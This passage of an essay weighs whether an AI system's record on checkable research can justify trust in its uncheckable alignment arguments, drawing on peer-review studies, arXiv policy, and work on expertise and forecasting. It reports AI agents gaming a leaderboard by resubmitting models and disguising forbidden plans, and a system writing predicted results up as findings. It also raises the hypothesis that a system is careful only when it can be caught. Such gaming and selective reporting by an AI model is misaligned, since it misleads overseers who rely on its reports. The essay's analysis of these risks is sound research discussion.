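An AI system also has no career to advance, which removes one reason people exaggerate their results but doesn't make the system honest. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a benchmark that put AI research systems into dilemmas designed to test their integrity, and 34.2% of the 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output. The dilemmas were deliberately difficult, so the figure doesn't measure how often problems occur in ordinary research.

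### Borrowing someone else's reputation

A developer could put its own reputation behind its models. In a 1996 paper, the economist Jean Tirole analysed how groups such as firms and professions acquire a collective reputation. When outsiders know little about an individual's past, they judge that person partly by the group's past. Each member's behaviour then affects how outsiders treat the others, and newcomers can suffer for what earlier members did.

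A company's AI models may share a reputation, since careless papers from one model could make people distrust its successors. This gives the company a reason to prevent such papers, and a large AI company has far more to lose than any single author. However, most papers written with its models come from its customers, and it can't check them all. If a thousand people publish papers with the same model and share the damage to its reputation equally, each bears only a thousandth of the damage they cause, so some may decide that being careful isn't worth the effort.

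A human co-author has a more direct stake in the paper. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes how researchers produced a paper with an AI system and had it accepted at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. Before submitting it, they checked the work thoroughly and edited the manuscript, and they took responsibility for its methods and claims.

The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose advice many journals follow, said in 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Because such a tool isn't a legal entity, it also can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has a similar rule and expects authors to disclose their use of AI. *Nature* and *Science* also refuse to list AI systems as authors. These rules are about accountability, so they would apply equally to an AI system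 that wrote excellent papers.

A human name on a paper gives readers someone to blame, but it doesn't guarantee that this person understood the paper. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of the editors-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, tested this on ten submissions that were due for rejection without review. He invited each submission's authors to talk about their paper, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026). One withdrew the paper, one said they were too busy, and one didn't turn up to the meeting.

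Shah met the other seven papers' authors, who ranged from undergraduates to university teachers. For three of the papers, the authors could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. Shah had picked the ten papers informally from a pile already heading for rejection, so the result is weak evidence about submissions in general, and he couldn't be sure how much AI had contributed to each. Still, readers who relied on the names on those three papers would have been trusting people who didn't know what their own papers said.

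### AI-written papers in front of human reviewers

AI-written papers have been through several kinds of review. In 2025, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers generated by The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough that the organisers would probably have accepted it. Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned to do whatever the outcome. The other two scored too low. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so three ordinary papers would get at most one acceptance about 22% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with the system writing either ordinary workshop papers or worse ones. The team's own researchers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

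Reviewers who see only a manuscript may also miss its flaws. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an independent test in which Beel and colleagues found incorrect or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts produced by The AI Scientist. The system also presented well-known techniques as new.

The FARS team gave its reviewers much more material, including each paper's code, logs and raw results. The team selected 88 volunteers, mostly PhD students with reviewing experience, and 55 of them wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. These reviewers knew that an AI system was the author. Tang and colleagues required them to compare each paper's claims with this material because they thought that AI-generated papers "cannot be reviewed under the usual assumption of good faith".

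The average rating was 3.17 on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. Only 16 papers averaged 6, and 14 of those had a single reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers, two reached the threshold. The papers scored best for presentation and worst for contribution, as one would expect if writing well has become easier than making a research contribution.

Volunteer reviewers reported integrity problems, such as invented citations or results they could not verify, in 39 of the 140 papers. They reported them in 44% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating and in 2% of those that gave a 6. A reviewer who finds an invented result will usually lower the rating, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the higher-rated papers were more honest. The reviewers saw no human-written papers, so nobody knows how many problems they would have found in those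 with the same access to code and logs.

A third comparison, reported in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), was more favourable. Ten medical experts scored AI-written manuscripts and published conference papers without knowing which were which, and rated them about equally. All the papers were about detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and the system's own developers ran the study. A well-defined task like this, with standard data and an obvious measure of success, probably suits an AI system better than most research does.

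When readers know that an AI system is the author, they may rate its work lower. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Tiffany Zhu and colleagues gave people rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing to read. People could not tell the human texts from the AI ones when the texts were unlabeled, but they strongly preferred texts labeled as human-written, even when the experimenters had swapped the labels.

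These were short texts for general readers, and the result may not carry over to researchers reviewing papers. Even if it does, the lower marks may not be a mistake. The average AI-written paper may be worse than the average human one. The label would then be evidence of quality, and using it would be the same kind of statistical discrimination that unknown human authors face. Good AI-written papers would get lower marks because of the bad ones. Researchers could easily adapt the finance experiment with Smith and Inoua to measure the penalty by putting an AI system's name on the manuscript for some of the reviewers.

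### AI reviewers and AI authors

AI-written papers often do better with AI reviewers than with human ones. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its system's papers scored higher with two automated reviewers than the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026. But in *MLReplicate* (2026), human experts were much more critical of the same AI-written papers than automated reviewers were. The experts saw only the ten of 37 papers that the automated process had accepted. Some of those had probably scored well by luck, so any second review would have been lower on average.

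Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison in *LLM-REVal* and later updated it with newer models. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had an AI system write a matching paper for each, using the same keywords. Three AI models then reviewed all 200 papers, and papers averaging at least 6 counted as accepted.

| AI reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
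|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The differences in average score are small, but many papers were close to the threshold, so the differences in acceptance are large. They are also troubling because nobody had run the experiments in the AI-written papers. To save money, the system had predicted the results and written them up as findings. Li and colleagues limited the size of the predicted improvements to match those in the human papers, but all three reviewers still preferred the AI-written papers on average.

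The team then asked 13 people with graduate training in computer science to compare 15 of the pairs, without telling them who had written which paper. Each pair was judged twice. Of the 30 judgements, 17 (56.7%) favoured the human paper, 10 (33.3%) favoured the AI paper, and the rest were ties. If the judges had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would happen about a quarter of the time.

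Li and colleagues had also picked the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers favoured the AI paper most. Any reviewer's most extreme judgements include some of its worst errors, so people were likely to disagree with these judgements more than with the rest. The comparison is reasonable evidence that people don't share the AI reviewers' strongest preferences for AI papers, but weak evidence that people prefer human papers in general.

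Style could account for some of the preference. When the team had a model polish 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The AI reviewers were also harder on papers about risks and failures, such as studies of bias or of ways to get around a model's safeguards. They scored these 0.3 to 0.5 points below papers that proposed new methods and had equally high ratings from human reviewers. Much alignment research is about how AI systems fail, so AI reviewers might undervalue it whoever wrote it.

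Not every study has found that AI reviewers favour AI authors. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a platform that accepts papers from both people and AI systems. Its AI reviewers gave lower average scores to the AI-generated submissions, both among papers that human experts accepted and among those they rejected. The submissions were real, unlike those in LLM-REVal, but they were not matched by topic. The AI-generated papers may have been worse, so the AI reviewers could have favoured their style and still scored them lower.

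These preferences already matter at conferences that rely on human reviewers. In an experiment, the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions, banned some reviewers from using language models. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey admitted to using one anyway. The ban had almost no effect on scores or decisions, although the experiment didn't look specifically at AI-written papers.

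AI reviews seem to predict which papers a conference will accept less well than human reviews do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared the two at ICLR 2026, among papers that had at least two reviews of each kind. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted paper had the higher average score from human reviewers about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI reviews. But area chairs made those decisions after reading the reviews, so they may just have trusted the human ones more.

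### Limits on what authors can post

Preprint servers have to deal with AI-written papers before any reviewer sees them. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 requests for help from its staff and moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that AI tools have removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. arXiv still lets authors use AI as a tool, but since 1 October it has limited how much each author can submit.

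arXiv's limit is two submissions a month, including any it rejects, according to the scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026). Avasthi objects that the pace of published science now depends on how much time arXiv's volunteers have, even though someone using AI tools can get from one question to the next in days. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, reported that the decision had sharpened a wider debate about protecting the scientific literature from low-quality AI output.

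The limit restores some of the deterrent to submitting a paper. An author with 50 drafts now has to choose among them, which should remove some of the worst. But the limit also makes selection more valuable to the author, and readers still won't know how many drafts the author discarded. Because the limit is the same for everyone, an author whose last 20 papers all held up can submit no more papers than a newcomer.

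LessWrong is an online forum where alignment researchers post many of their arguments. In a March 2025 policy, its moderators told people writing with AI help to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. A 40-page paper of 16,000 words would need a little over five hours. That would be enough time to notice that a symbol had no meaning, but perhaps not to find a missing case in the argument. The moderators also can't check how long anyone spent.

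Another arXiv rule affects conceptual work more directly. In autumn 2025, Avasthi notes, arXiv announced that it would post position papers and review articles only after they had passed peer review, largely because of worries about AI-generated text. Many alignment papers are position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. Their authors used to be able to post them and let anyone interested judge the argument. Now they must first persuade reviewers at a journal or conference, who have even more reason to look for a name they trust when there are no experiments to check.

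## The argument for letting a checkable record stand in for reputation

An AI system has no career behind it, but it can have a list of results. Suppose a system has proved hundreds of theorems, repaired thousands of programs and found training methods that measurably improve other models' behaviour. A reviewer with a 40-page safety argument and one free day might accept that list in place of a respected author's name. The argument for doing so has four premises:

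1. The system succeeds on a large share of checkable research tasks.
2. The record of those tasks is complete, and it belongs to the system that is now writing.
3. Whatever produces the system's success on checkable tasks also produces success on uncheckable conceptual work.
4. The system works as carefully, and reports as candidly, when nobody can check.

If all four are true, the system's conceptual work deserves as much credence as work by a human author with a comparable record. That credence can still fall short of blind trust, since Yudkowsky and Christiano were both well regarded by alignment researchers, and at least one of them was wrong about the points where they disagreed.

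### How a novice can check an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out the basic inference in *Experts* (2001), where he asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. The layperson has no reliable opinions in the field and no time to form any. A juror who didn't see the crime has a similar problem with two conflicting eyewitnesses, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence that might help a layperson judge experts in a similar way, and thought that past track records might be the best.

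To mark an expert's past answers, a layperson needs to know the right ones. Goldman argued that this isn't circular, because a claim is out of a layperson's reach only from a particular position. In 2001, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the street there will be able to tell. If the same person keeps making such predictions and they keep coming true, onlookers can conclude that this person knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy.

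Repairs can be checked in the same way. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that it started working again after the engineer's visit. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for a right answer when a question has many possible answers. A person guessing at random has about one chance in 1,000 of getting ten yes-or-no questions right in a row, and about the same chance of getting a single question right when it has 1,000 possible answers. Goldman's examples are a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon.

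Goldman thought that if an expert has a proven record, a layperson also has some reason to trust the people that expert trains or vouches for. But he admitted that a layperson often can't get access to the record. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to look up how an expert witness's earlier opinions turned out.

Some alignment arguments, like eclipse predictions, should become easier to check with time. For example, whether a training method keeps more capable systems honest should become clearer once those systems exist. But Goldman's inference applies only within a field. He defines an expert as someone who knows many truths in a field and can use them to answer new questions in that field, so a run of correct eclipse predictions supports trust in the next one. The argument for AI systems works only if theorems, software and safety arguments count as one field, or at least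 draw on the same ability, and Goldman gives no reason to assume that.

### People rarely check human reputations either

Ozzie Gooen, who has spent years building software for estimation and decision analysis, has made a similar case for AI systems that do strategic thinking. He wants them to earn trust by repeatedly performing well on things people can verify. He argues that the most trusted human intellectuals rely largely on public information and careful analysis, and that an AI system could do the same. High-level strategy is hard to verify, but that is equally true when humans do it. Gooen suggests prediction markets as one test, and expects most prominent humans would refuse to take such tests.

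Gooen offers reasons more than data, but he seems right that people seldom check human reputations. *Why Experts are Almost Always Wrong*, in Smithsonian Magazine, reports the psychologist Philip Tetlock's conclusion that experts who make predictions are often wrong and almost never called out on it. Sceptics mentioned in a Project Syndicate article suspect that more famous pundits may even have worse judgement. Researchers face closer scrutiny than pundits, but a reviewer who trusts a respected author is usually relying on a vague memory that the author's earlier work held up.

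Anyone who accepts human reputations therefore can't consistently dismiss an AI system's record merely because it is indirect evidence. But a human's reputation may still be stronger evidence, because people have spent their lives noticing which human abilities go together and have much less experience with AI systems. A respected alignment researcher has also usually written conceptual work that colleagues have argued over for years, which a system known only for theorems and code has not.

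### What AI systems had done by late 2026

The clearest successes are in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a challenge that gave entrants a week in February to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models. The questions came from papers that the organisers had written but not released, so the models couldn't look up the answers. Five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did about six of Google DeepMind's, although experts disagreed about one of those.

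Larger results followed. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, lists OpenAI's disproof in May of the unit distance conjecture (an 80-year-old geometry problem), two code-breaking results that Anthropic published in July, and ten more mathematical results from OpenAI in August. One of the ten concerned a problem in quantum computing theory. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes spending a couple of years on that topic as a graduate student and producing some of their proudest work.

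An assessment of AI systems can go out of date in less time than a journal takes to review a paper. In August, Schneier still judged AI models nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians, and noted that Anthropic had published an attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis. Three months later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude.

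In software, the usual measure is the time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, give this definition in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon doubled about every four months in METR's original analysis, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For an update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports their finding that models were still improving rapidly but had become harder to measure.

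The exact horizons are uncertain because they depend on METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in those estimates would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A ten-hour horizon, for example, could be anywhere from about four to 23 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Whatever its exact horizon, a model fails half the time on tasks of that length, so whether it succeeds on "a large share" of tasks depends on how long they are.

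The track record closest to alignment research comes from an Anthropic project in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper on it. After an AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result.

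The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Each behaviour had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their results, which punishes a method that neglects any one test. If a method achieved 81% of the possible improvement on one test and 4% on another, the ordinary average would be 42.5%, but the geometric mean would be √(0.81 × 0.04), or 18%. These were the best results:

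| Behaviour | Methods tried | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
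| Hallucination (claims that the source doesn't support) | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 221 | 26% |

For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. Side effects are less clear. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of the behaviours.

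As a baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours to develop them. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky ones. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

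In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same audit, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

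AI systems succeed on many checkable research tasks, including some in alignment. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that existing tests can measure, and say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard for people to supervise.

### Counting the failures

In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success. Brown didn't say how many, and ten successes in 12 attempts would be a very different record from ten in 500.

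First Proof gives a fairer picture because its ten questions were fixed in advance and both companies posted answers to all of them. A reader can put OpenAI's success rate at five out of ten, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

Chen and colleagues also kept an unusually complete record. Each agent had to finalise its paper before seeing the result, and the leaderboard ranked every method. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In the others, agents copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but the resubmissions show that an AI researcher can try to report its results selectively without help from its developer.

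Companies also have commercial reasons to keep records private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

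Even a complete record has limits, which a piece of statistics called the rule of three makes precise. If a system fails on a proportion p of tasks, its chance of completing n tasks with no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 tasks, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%, and smaller when p is higher. So 300 straight successes put the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. After n straight successes, the limit is roughly 3/n, which gives 3% for 100 tasks and 0.1% for 3,000.

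The rule works only if every failure is reported. A system that fails 10% of the time needs about 333 attempts to collect 300 successes. If its developer publishes only the successes, a reader who applies the rule will think the system fails at most 1% of the time.

Proof checkers routinely filter out failures. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 proofs, a checker accepts 300, and the developer publishes those 300. Every published proof is correct, which is all a mathematician needs. But the system's next draft has only a 30% chance of being right, and a conceptual argument is like an unchecked draft, because there is no checker to reject it. Human mathematicians throw away bad drafts too, but mostly by using their own judgement, which they can also apply to conceptual arguments. To judge an AI system's conceptual work, a reader would want to know how often its drafts were right before anything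 checked them.

The rule of three also applies only to tasks drawn from the same pool. After 300 correct proofs, the failure rate on safety arguments could still be anything. Even within the pool, a system that always failed on one kind of task, making up 0.5% of the total, would have about a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure.

Benchmark tasks may differ considerably from everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. For an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. These are one commentator's calculations, and they combine measurements made in different ways, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But differences in measurement alone probably don't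 explain so large a gap. Chen and colleagues also used a narrow selection, including a behaviour only if good tests for it existed and the model had clear room to improve.

It can also be hard to say whose record a result belongs to. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge described guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Chinese science site 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) reports that only a four-page note and the code are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how Claude would have done without an expert number theorist choosing the direction.

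A new model raises the same difficulty, since it has no record of its own at release. Goldman's point about trainees might justify some trust in it based on its predecessor's record, if the same company built both in much the same way. But Goldman also noted that some experts are better than others at passing on what they know, and a company can change how it trains a model without telling anyone.

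### Experts nobody can calibrate

The premise that skill carries over from checkable to conceptual work faces an objection that the philosopher Sarah McGrath has raised about moral experts. She thinks that moral questions have right answers and that some people may be better than others at finding them, but that it is hard to tell who those people are.

In *#13 Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath explained that anyone can test a weather app by going outside, or a cobbler by wearing the shoes. This is calibration, which means comparing someone's judgements with answers obtained in some other way. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree about many moral questions, and there is no such independent check on which of them is more reliable. People have to use their own moral judgement. The interviewers drew out the consequence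 that people with poor moral judgement will tend to pick experts who share their mistakes. By contrast, someone with no sense of direction can still recognise a good guide by whether the guide gets them to their destination.

*Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) traces the objection to a 2008 paper in which McGrath wrote that ethics has no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". Qualifications don't provide such a check either. Singer had proposed that moral experts reason logically, know the main ethical theories and the relevant facts, and have time to reflect. McGrath replied that any attentive undergraduate in a moral philosophy course would qualify, and that professors who meet all these conditions still disagree. Cholbi similarly argues that the conditions for moral expertise depend on which moral theory one accepts.

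In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath presented moral deference as a problem for people who believe in objective moral truths. If there are such truths, it is odd that taking someone's word about them seems so much stranger than taking a physicist's word about physics. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains this by comparing moral deference to deferring to an equal, which seems strange on any subject. If that is right, good evidence that the other person was more reliable would make deference reasonable, but McGrath thinks such evidence is hard to get.

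The same problem arises when the supposed expert is an AI system. Its record on proofs shows only how good it is at proofs. To find out whether that skill extends to safety arguments, someone would have to check a number of its safety arguments, and anyone who could do that reliably would have much less need for the record.

One reply is that some of the answers will arrive later, as with Goldman's eclipse. This reply works better for alignment than for ethics, because many safety arguments predict how future systems will behave. But some questions, such as whether a mathematical definition captures the danger people were worried about, may never get a clear answer. And the first arguments to become testable will mostly be about systems close to today's, so they may be easier than the ones that matter most.

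McGrath herself has suggested another kind of evidence. If two people often disagree about moral questions, and one of them usually comes to agree with the other after more thought or experience, that person has some reason to trust the other about their current disagreements. Reviewers could similarly record how often they come to agree with an AI system after first disagreeing with it. But a very persuasive system would win people over whether or not it was right, so the record would be stronger evidence if reviewers changed their minds months later, through their own work, than if they did so while reading the system's arguments.

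McGrath also accepted that history provides some evidence. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were ahead of their time, Bentham on the treatment of animals and Mill on the rights of women. She agreed that a good record of this kind counts in utilitarianism's favour, though a fair test would compare it with the records of rival theories and include the times utilitarians were confidently wrong, which people may be less likely to remember. McGrath concluded that moral experts are harder to calibrate than weather apps, but that the difference is one of degree.

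McGrath conceded a point to another philosopher, Nathan King, that bears more directly on whether skill carries over. She agreed that abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' moral judgement. As Sherman points out, nobody has an independent check showing that financial interests make moral views less accurate. The evidence for this comes from other subjects, where people can see that bias leads to mistakes. McGrath therefore accepted an inference from questions people can check to questions they can't.

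A system's record on checkable work is probably better evidence of faults in its conceptual work than of skill. A good conceptual argument needs sound logic, knowledge of the field and a sense of which cases matter, and a serious weakness in any of these can ruin it. A system that often makes logical errors in checkable work will probably make them in conceptual work too, but one that makes none may still overlook the cases that matter.

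On a more optimistic view, good reasoning is a general ability. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) suggests, half seriously, that someone who doesn't want to study economics could look for economists who believed, while the idea was still unpopular, that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture. Those economists had picked out a true claim from many competing ones, and perhaps they could do it again in their own field. With an AI system, the same model writes both the proofs and the safety arguments, which might make it an even better candidate. But developers have trained models directly on mathematics and coding because software can check the answers, as Newsroom America notes, so some of the skill may be specific to such tasks.

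Skill at checkable tasks can also carry over partly to conceptual work. Suppose that the two skills have a correlation of 0.3, and that a system is two standard deviations better than the average researcher at checkable tasks. The best guess would then put it 0.6 standard deviations above average at conceptual work, or better than roughly 73% of researchers. With a correlation of 0.8, the figure would be 1.6, or better than about 95%. In either case, a reviewer might reasonably give the system's arguments some extra credence, but would need something like the higher correlation to treat it as a leading expert. This calculation assumes that the two skills are as correlated in AI systems as they are in people.

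### Good work when nobody can check

A system might be able to do good conceptual work and still not do it. Goldman separates an expert's interests from the expert's competence for this reason. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, but they did not obviously lack competent researchers.

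An AI company has a similar interest in hearing that its next model is safe, and it trains the system that writes the assessment. Even without the company asking for a favourable answer, the system may learn to produce reassuring conclusions wherever the evidence doesn't settle the question, if the people or models that grade its work during training prefer them. Grading would tend to correct this habit on checkable tasks, where a wrong answer would lose marks, but a 40-page argument about systems that don't yet exist contains many claims that the evidence can't settle.

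A longer list of successes on checkable tasks would do little to rule out that a system is careful only when somebody could catch its mistakes. If the system can tell which tasks are checkable, it could complete 300 of them carefully and then cut corners on a safety argument that nobody can check. Until then, its record would look the same as that of a system that is always careful.

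## Whether human experts' proven skill carries over to questions nobody can check

Trust in a human author's untestable arguments also depends on skill carrying over from questions that can be checked to ones that can't. If it carries over poorly even in people, an AI system's track record has a lower standard to meet, but human reputations would also deserve less trust. Psychologists have studied closely related questions for decades, including when experience makes judgement reliable and which experts can predict the future.

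### When experience produces skill

Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman's formative experience was as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he understood each one, until the training school's results showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) looked for where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

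Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions, because the babies showed real signs of illness and the nurses soon learned whether their judgments were right. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers have much less to learn from, because if public information reliably showed that a share was cheap, its price would already have risen.

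People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

The two conditions apply to tasks more than to people. In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed evidence on many professions and found real expertise among mathematicians, physicists, chess masters and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. They add that neither the professionals nor the people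 watching them can easily tell where the expertise stops, and that the expert's confidence doesn't help them tell.

Conceptual research on AI safety probably produces fractionated expertise too. Colleagues may point out within days that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises or that a definition leaves out an obvious case, so experienced researchers should become good at avoiding such mistakes. But they may wait years to learn whether an assumption holds for far more capable systems, and even then the answer may be ambiguous. Praise comes much sooner, and it teaches researchers what their colleagues find convincing. A famous researcher who calls an approach promising may also attract the money and students that make it look successful.

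Kahneman and Klein were writing about quick intuitive judgements. A 40-page argument is written slowly, and other people can examine it line by line, but its author still relies heavily on intuition to decide which assumptions need defending and which objections are serious.

### What made political forecasters accurate

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, this made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock asked 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics to give probabilities for future events, then waited to see what happened.

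Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As Kahneman and Klein summarise them, the experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Doctorates and years of experience made little difference, and the experts whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. An expert's style of thinking predicted accuracy better. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

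Kahneman and Klein attribute experts' failure at long-term historical forecasting to the task rather than to the experts. They argue that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but they doubt that anyone could have said how.

Shorter-range forecasts proved more manageable. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting competition. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers won it with volunteers, beating even the agency's analysts. They picked out the most accurate 2% of their forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams.

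Mellers and colleagues report that those people stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. If they had merely been lucky, most should have slipped back towards the average within a year. They had suitable abilities and habits of thought, practice at the task, strong motivation and good teammates. Their sustained accuracy is probably the best evidence that one kind of proven skill carries over from subject to subject.

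Experts' proven skill has not carried over well to forecasting AI progress. Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis until about 2054. The Lean proof of the hypothesis appeared less than two years after the survey. All of these researchers had published at leading conferences, but knowing how to build AI systems apparently did not make them good at predicting what those systems would do.

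All these questions had answers within a few years. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found too little data to say whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones.

### Forecasting the end of the century

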